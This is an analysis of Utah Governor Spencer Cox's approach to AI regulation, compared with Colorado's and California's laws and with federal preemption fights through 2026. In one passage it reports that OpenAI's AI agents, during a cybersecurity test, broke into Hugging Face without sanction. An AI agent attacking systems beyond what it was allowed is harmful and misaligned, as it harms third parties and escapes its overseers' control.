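Utah and California are much closer on chatbots. California's SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to say that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Cox gives sexualized chatbots for children as an example of a use the state should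 regulate.

Utah's failed HB 438 would have been stricter than California's SB 243 on one point, since it required a reminder every hour. HB 452, which Utah did pass, covers only mental health chatbots, but it also restricts the sale of users' data, which SB 243 does not address. The states differ more on enforcement, since California lets people who are harmed sue the operator, while Utah leaves enforcement of HB 452 to the state. Colorado passed a chatbot safety law in 2026, so Utah is now the only one of the three without a general law on companion chatbots.

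### Acting before or after the evidence

The states disagree mainly over whether to impose duties before anyone has shown harm or after studying the problem. In *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation*, Langehennig describes Colorado's 2024 act as an attempt to govern high-risk systems before they could do real damage. Cox and Busse prefer to study first, as Utah did before passing HB 452.

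Colorado's defenders would dispute that the state acted before there was any harm. Consumer advocates told The Colorado Sun in 2024 that AI was already discriminating in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senate President James Coleman, who sponsored the 2026 law, described applying for a job as Rashad and hearing nothing, then getting the same job two weeks later as James. He discovered the difference in treatment only by applying twice, which shows why this kind of discrimination is hard to catch, although his story does not involve AI. Rejected applicants who do not know that software was involved cannot complain about it, so a state that waits for complaints will see few. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated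 Decision-Making Technology* presents the sponsors' case that people who lose a job or a home because of an automated decision deserve to know what went into it and to have a chance to correct mistakes.

This is a problem for the Utah method because companies come to Utah's AI office when they want relief from a rule, and an employer that screens résumés has no Utah AI rule to seek relief from. The office could still choose to study hiring, as it studied mental health, but it is unlikely to learn of the problem through its agreements.

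The case for acting early is simpler for frontier models, because if one helps someone carry out an attack that kills thousands of people, it will be too late to learn from a pilot program.

Critics of Colorado's 2024 act argued that legislators did not understand what they were requiring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Polis to veto it because nobody had first identified the gaps in existing law. The Colorado Technology Association complained that the definition of AI could describe all software, and that rejected people could appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated. Even Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time." Polis asked for amendments, and in 2025 his office said he also supported blocking state AI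 laws for several years so that Congress could write a national one, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*.

Colorado's experience supports Cox on this point. The state passed a broad law, spent two years trying to fix it, and ended up with a much lighter one. But the 2026 law still requires much more than Utah does, and it passed almost unanimously, with support from both parties. Telling people that software helped reject them costs little compared with an impact assessment, and it produces the evidence that a cautious state says it wants. Requiring notice early therefore makes sense, even if heavier duties should wait.

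California's experience suggests that when to regulate AI and what to regulate are separate questions. Newsom vetoed a bill he thought was poorly grounded, asked experts to study the problem, and signed a lighter law a year later. Cox recommends roughly the same order, but in California it led to a law regulating AI development.

### Costs and benefits so far

There is very little evidence about what any of these laws cost or prevent. Reason Foundation cites a forecast by an American Enterprise Institute analyst that a California rule similar to Colorado's 2024 act would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year. That is minor for a large retailer but a lot for a startup, especially if several states have different rules. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its new rules will cost businesses, which is a fair criticism because they take effect in a few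 weeks.

The benefits of the Colorado and California laws are also unclear. Colorado's 2024 act cannot have prevented much discrimination, because its duties never took effect. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and aims at disasters that are rare. Colorado also seems to expect little enforcement of its new law, since the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half of one employee.

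## Who should regulate: the states, Congress or both

Utah, Colorado and California can write such different AI laws only because Congress has not stopped them. Cox has consistently said that states should stay free to regulate how people use AI, but his view of what the federal government should do about AI development has changed more.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill," with a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any state law or regulation" addressing AI or automated decision-making, according to *Attorney General Mayes Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (Arizona Attorney General's Office). A later Senate version dropped the outright ban. Instead, it offered $500 million in AI infrastructure grants only to states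 that paused enforcement of their AI laws, KSL reported.

Deseret News reported that Cox accepted that a hodgepodge of state laws would hurt the country, but did not want a moratorium to undermine Utah's approach. The House text had no exception for Utah, so its ban on enforcing any AI law would also have covered the state's disclosure rules and its law on mental health chatbots.

Later in June, Cox and 16 other Republican governors signed a letter, published by the Republican Governors Association, that praised the rest of the package and asked Congress to let states protect people from the misuse of AI. The governors cited Utah's disclosure law as an example and called such laws "commonsense changes that every state, and Congress, should get behind." They were defending other states' laws too, which went further than asking for an exemption for Utah. Forty state attorneys general from both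 parties also opposed the moratorium.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That count overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. The White House was trying again within months.

### December 2025: a national framework and an executive order

At Utah's AI summit on December 2, while a new attempt at federal preemption was under discussion, Cox said states must act if Congress would not. He told executives there that government should not tell them how to develop AI, but that a sexualized chatbot for children was "the government's business," Cabrera reported.

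Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override many state AI laws, though not those on child safety.

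Groups representing legislatures, cities, mayors and state technology officials harshly criticized the order, saying it "risks weakening protections for Americans," according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026).

Cox's fullest reply was the National Review article he wrote with Busse and Moss, published a week after the order. Utah Policy summarized it as a call for a strong national framework that also protects families, workers and human agency. According to the listing on the State of Utah's *News & Media* page, a national framework is "essential," and states can help make sure that AI's deployment is good for people. So Cox wanted a national framework nine months before his September 2026 letter, although he had not yet said much about what it should require of developers.

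### The case for one national rule

The White House's case is stronger than the Senate vote suggests. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California requires a change, people in Utah get the changed model too, even though they cannot vote for California's legislators. With fifty states writing rules, the strictest large state could in effect set national policy, and developers might have to satisfy conflicting requirements.

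The costs would also be harder for small companies to bear. OpenAI can afford lawyers to follow fifty legislatures, but a company with ten employees cannot. Cox should find this argument particularly hard to dismiss, since he wants the country to have thousands of AI companies.

National security is another argument for federal regulation. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign AI programs and about the attacks a model might make possible, and only the federal government can negotiate with China or control exports. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would have Congress ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced AI, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The framework also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which Utah uses.

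Preemption can be narrow and temporary. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override only "certain" state laws for a limited period while it develops a lasting national framework. The signatories noted that Congress has used preemption in many sectors to create "a single, predictable standard."

These arguments are good reasons for Congress to write a national standard, but much weaker reasons to block state laws before it has written one. Blocking state laws first would also remove some of the pressure on Congress to pass a standard, because a company that faces no state rules has less reason to want federal ones.

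The arguments against state regulation are weaker for rules on how AI is used than for rules on how it is developed. A chatbot company can show an hourly reminder to children in Utah and not to children in Nevada. Training a separate model for each state would be far more expensive.

### HB 286 and the White House

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, tested the White House's position in early 2026 with HB 286. The bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow plans to prevent catastrophic harm and protect children. It would also have required them to report safety incidents to the state and barred them from punishing employees who raised safety concerns.

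In February the White House told Utah in a memo that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill," according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). That ruled out negotiating over amendments. The objection fits the argument for one national rule, since HB 286 regulated developers and not just their products in Utah. But it is hard to justify calling the whole bill unfixable. The legislature could have cut the duties on catastrophic risk and kept the child protection plans, and Trump's order had exempted child safety laws from the preemption it proposed.

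At the Politico summit in Washington that month, Cox acknowledged the logic of Trump's plan for American dominance in AI but said it should not come at the expense of state safety laws, Route Fifty reported. He gave the example of one use of AI, sexualized chatbots for children.

Cox does not seem to have endorsed HB 286, though he defended Utah's right to make AI policy. His own principles gave him a reason to hesitate. The bill would not have told companies how to train a model, but it would have put duties on them because they had developed one. The legislature did not pass it before the session ended in March, so Cox never had to decide whether to sign it.

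### The Hugging Face break-in and the September letter

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, but the attack was unsanctioned, KSL reported.

The incident exposes a gap in Utah's approach. The company was testing its own AI, with no customers or public chatbot involved, so a state law on disclosure or companion chatbots would not have applied.

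Cox raised the break-in on CBS's *Face the Nation* on September 13. He said it "should be very concerning to everyone" and that he was "embarrassed" by Congress's response to just about everything, KSL reported. Although the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a global slowdown, Cox said he was not calling for a moratorium or for "shutting things down." He admitted that government often gets technology wrong too, but thought it should be "at the table" with industry.

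The next day he published an open letter. He asked Congress for a "consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI," according to KSL. His requests included:

- a duty on developers to report safety incidents
- legal protection for whistleblowers
- tests of the most advanced models by independent evaluators
- a ban on selling China the components it needs for advanced AI.

Cox wanted assurance from the leading AI labs that "model capability does not outpace controllability." He asked leaders in other states to promote pro-human AI.

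The request to the labs is the most ambitious and the vaguest. If a lab found a new model too capable to control, it would have to delay the model or limit its capabilities. Cox rejected a general pause, but taking this request seriously could mean pausing individual models, a decision he left to the companies.

Trump took the opposite view the same day, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. He also called the concerns about AI a "HOAX" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

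Trump has a point about existing law, since breaking into a company's computers is already a crime. But prosecutors can act only after the damage, and hacking laws generally require intent, which is hard to show when AI agents start an attack that nobody ordered. Incident reports and independent evaluations could reveal a problem earlier. The argument about China is also weaker against Cox's letter than against a pause, because Cox proposed slowing China down by cutting off its access to components.

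Two weeks later Trump and technology leaders signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of AI. ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." External reviews are close to the independent evaluations Cox had asked for. But the accord is voluntary, and a company is most likely to abandon it when a review would delay an important release.

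### The governors' principles

In the week of the accord, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, said he was forming a bipartisan group of governors to respond to growing concern about AI and to federal inaction, ABC News reported. Moore said the federal government had a unique role, but that without its leadership governors "cannot just sit on our hands." Cox became one of the group's four leaders, along with Moore, Mike Braun of Indiana and Josh Stein of North Carolina.

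The governors published their principles on November 22. The federal government would handle national and international risks from developing AI, and states would govern how AI is used within their own areas of responsibility, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers of advanced models would have to undergo independent safety reviews and report serious security breaches and safety incidents. Safeguards would match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments would review them regularly as the technology changes. The governors also want help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and rules that do not favor large companies over small ones.

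Cox had already been saying much of this. He separates development from use and prefers rules based on evidence, and his September letter covered both independent reviews and incident reports. The principles therefore show that governors from both parties can accept his position, but not that he persuaded them.

The governors' principles also partly address the patchwork problem, since one of their purposes is to "promote consistency across state frameworks," according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). If states voluntarily copied one another's definitions and disclosure rules, companies would face fewer conflicts and Congress would have less reason to step in. But governors cannot bind their legislatures. Utah's legislature rejected a chatbot bill after Cox had said he expected one.

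Charles (2026), in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, criticized the four for demanding a say in regulation while conceding that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. This is a poor objection to incident reports and independent evaluations, which help a government learn about AI, though it is a fair warning against detailed technical rules. The criticism also applies to Congress at least as much as to the states.

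Congress may soon have to decide who regulates AI. Charles reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the Great American AI Act could pass before the end of 2026. The bill builds on a draft he released in June with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would create a federal framework and preempt state AI laws for three years. It would bar states from targeting model development but let them regulate use.

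That is close to the division Cox has asked for, but whether it would be good policy depends on what the federal framework requires. The draft's limit on development laws would threaten California's SB 53. Developers would face stronger oversight than they do now if Congress replaced SB 53 with the duties in Cox's letter. Relying on voluntary commitments instead would weaken oversight, and states could not fill the gap for three years. The governors wrote that they will judge any preemption against their association's principles of federalism, which leaves them room to oppose a bad version.

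Utah would also have to worry about how courts interpret "development." If the easiest way to limit what a chatbot says to a child is to change the model, a company could argue that the limit regulates development and that federal law therefore blocks it.

### Laboratories of democracy

Supporters of state AI laws often call the states "laboratories of democracy." The phrase comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Other states could then copy what worked. Fiefia and Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, have both used this argument. Matsui cited Utah's AI Policy Act in a letter against preemption.

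Cox does not seem to have used the phrase about AI, but he makes the same argument. When he and Busse urged other states and federal agencies to consider the Utah model, they were offering the results of an experiment. Utah's AI office runs a "learning laboratory."

The obvious objection is that a large state's experiment also affects other states. If California's rules slow down a frontier model, they slow it down for everyone, so Brandeis's condition fails. The experiment also becomes hard to learn from, because every state is using models built under California's rules, which leaves nothing to compare the results with.

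This is a strong objection to state laws on development, but a weak one to most state laws on use. Utah's test of AI prescription renewals puts patients in Utah at risk, and other states can wait for the results. Utah is also too small to force its rules on the country as California can. The laboratories argument therefore supports Cox's division of the work better than it supports leaving everything to the states.

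Even for development, state laws can give Congress something to copy. California has already defined "frontier model" and "critical safety incident" and set deadlines for reporting such incidents. Congress benefits from seeing how companies comply with those rules before it writes its own, although other states never agreed to take part in this test.

### Reversal or division of labor

Cox's September requests look a lot like the bill he had not endorsed in February.

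| | Cox's letter to Congress | Utah's HB 286 (failed) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would regulate | Federal government | Utah | California |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plans | Not among the requests KSL lists | Yes, including child protection | Yes |
| Independent evaluations | Yes | Not required | Not required, but developers must disclose the part outside evaluators played |
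| Limits on sales to China | Yes | No | No |

Cox's request for independent evaluations went further than either state bill. An independent evaluation has someone outside the company check the model, whereas a published safety plan contains the company's description of its own precautions. The effect of evaluations would depend on what a regulator could do after a bad result. It would have real power over development if it could block the release, but much less if it could only publish the result. Cox's reported requests do not specify which powers a regulator would have.

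The letter is consistent with what Cox had said about the states. His main objection to state rules on development was that fifty sets of them would be a hodgepodge, which a single federal framework avoids. He had already called for such a framework in December 2025, and the governors' principles explicitly divide federal and state roles.

Cox did change his mind about whether government at any level should regulate AI development. At the December summit he had said that government, not just the states, should stay out of how companies develop AI. By September he wanted federal law to make developers report incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models. Neither duty tells a company how to build AI, so he could defend both as consistent with his earlier position. But the same defense applies to most of SB 53 and HB 286, so if he used it, he could still object to states writing those bills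 but not to most of what they required.

Cox's view of what should happen if Congress does nothing is less clear. In December, talking mainly about protecting children, he said that states must act in that case. The same reasoning would justify a state law like HB 286 if frontier models are as dangerous as he now says. Yet in September he asked other states only to promote pro-human AI.
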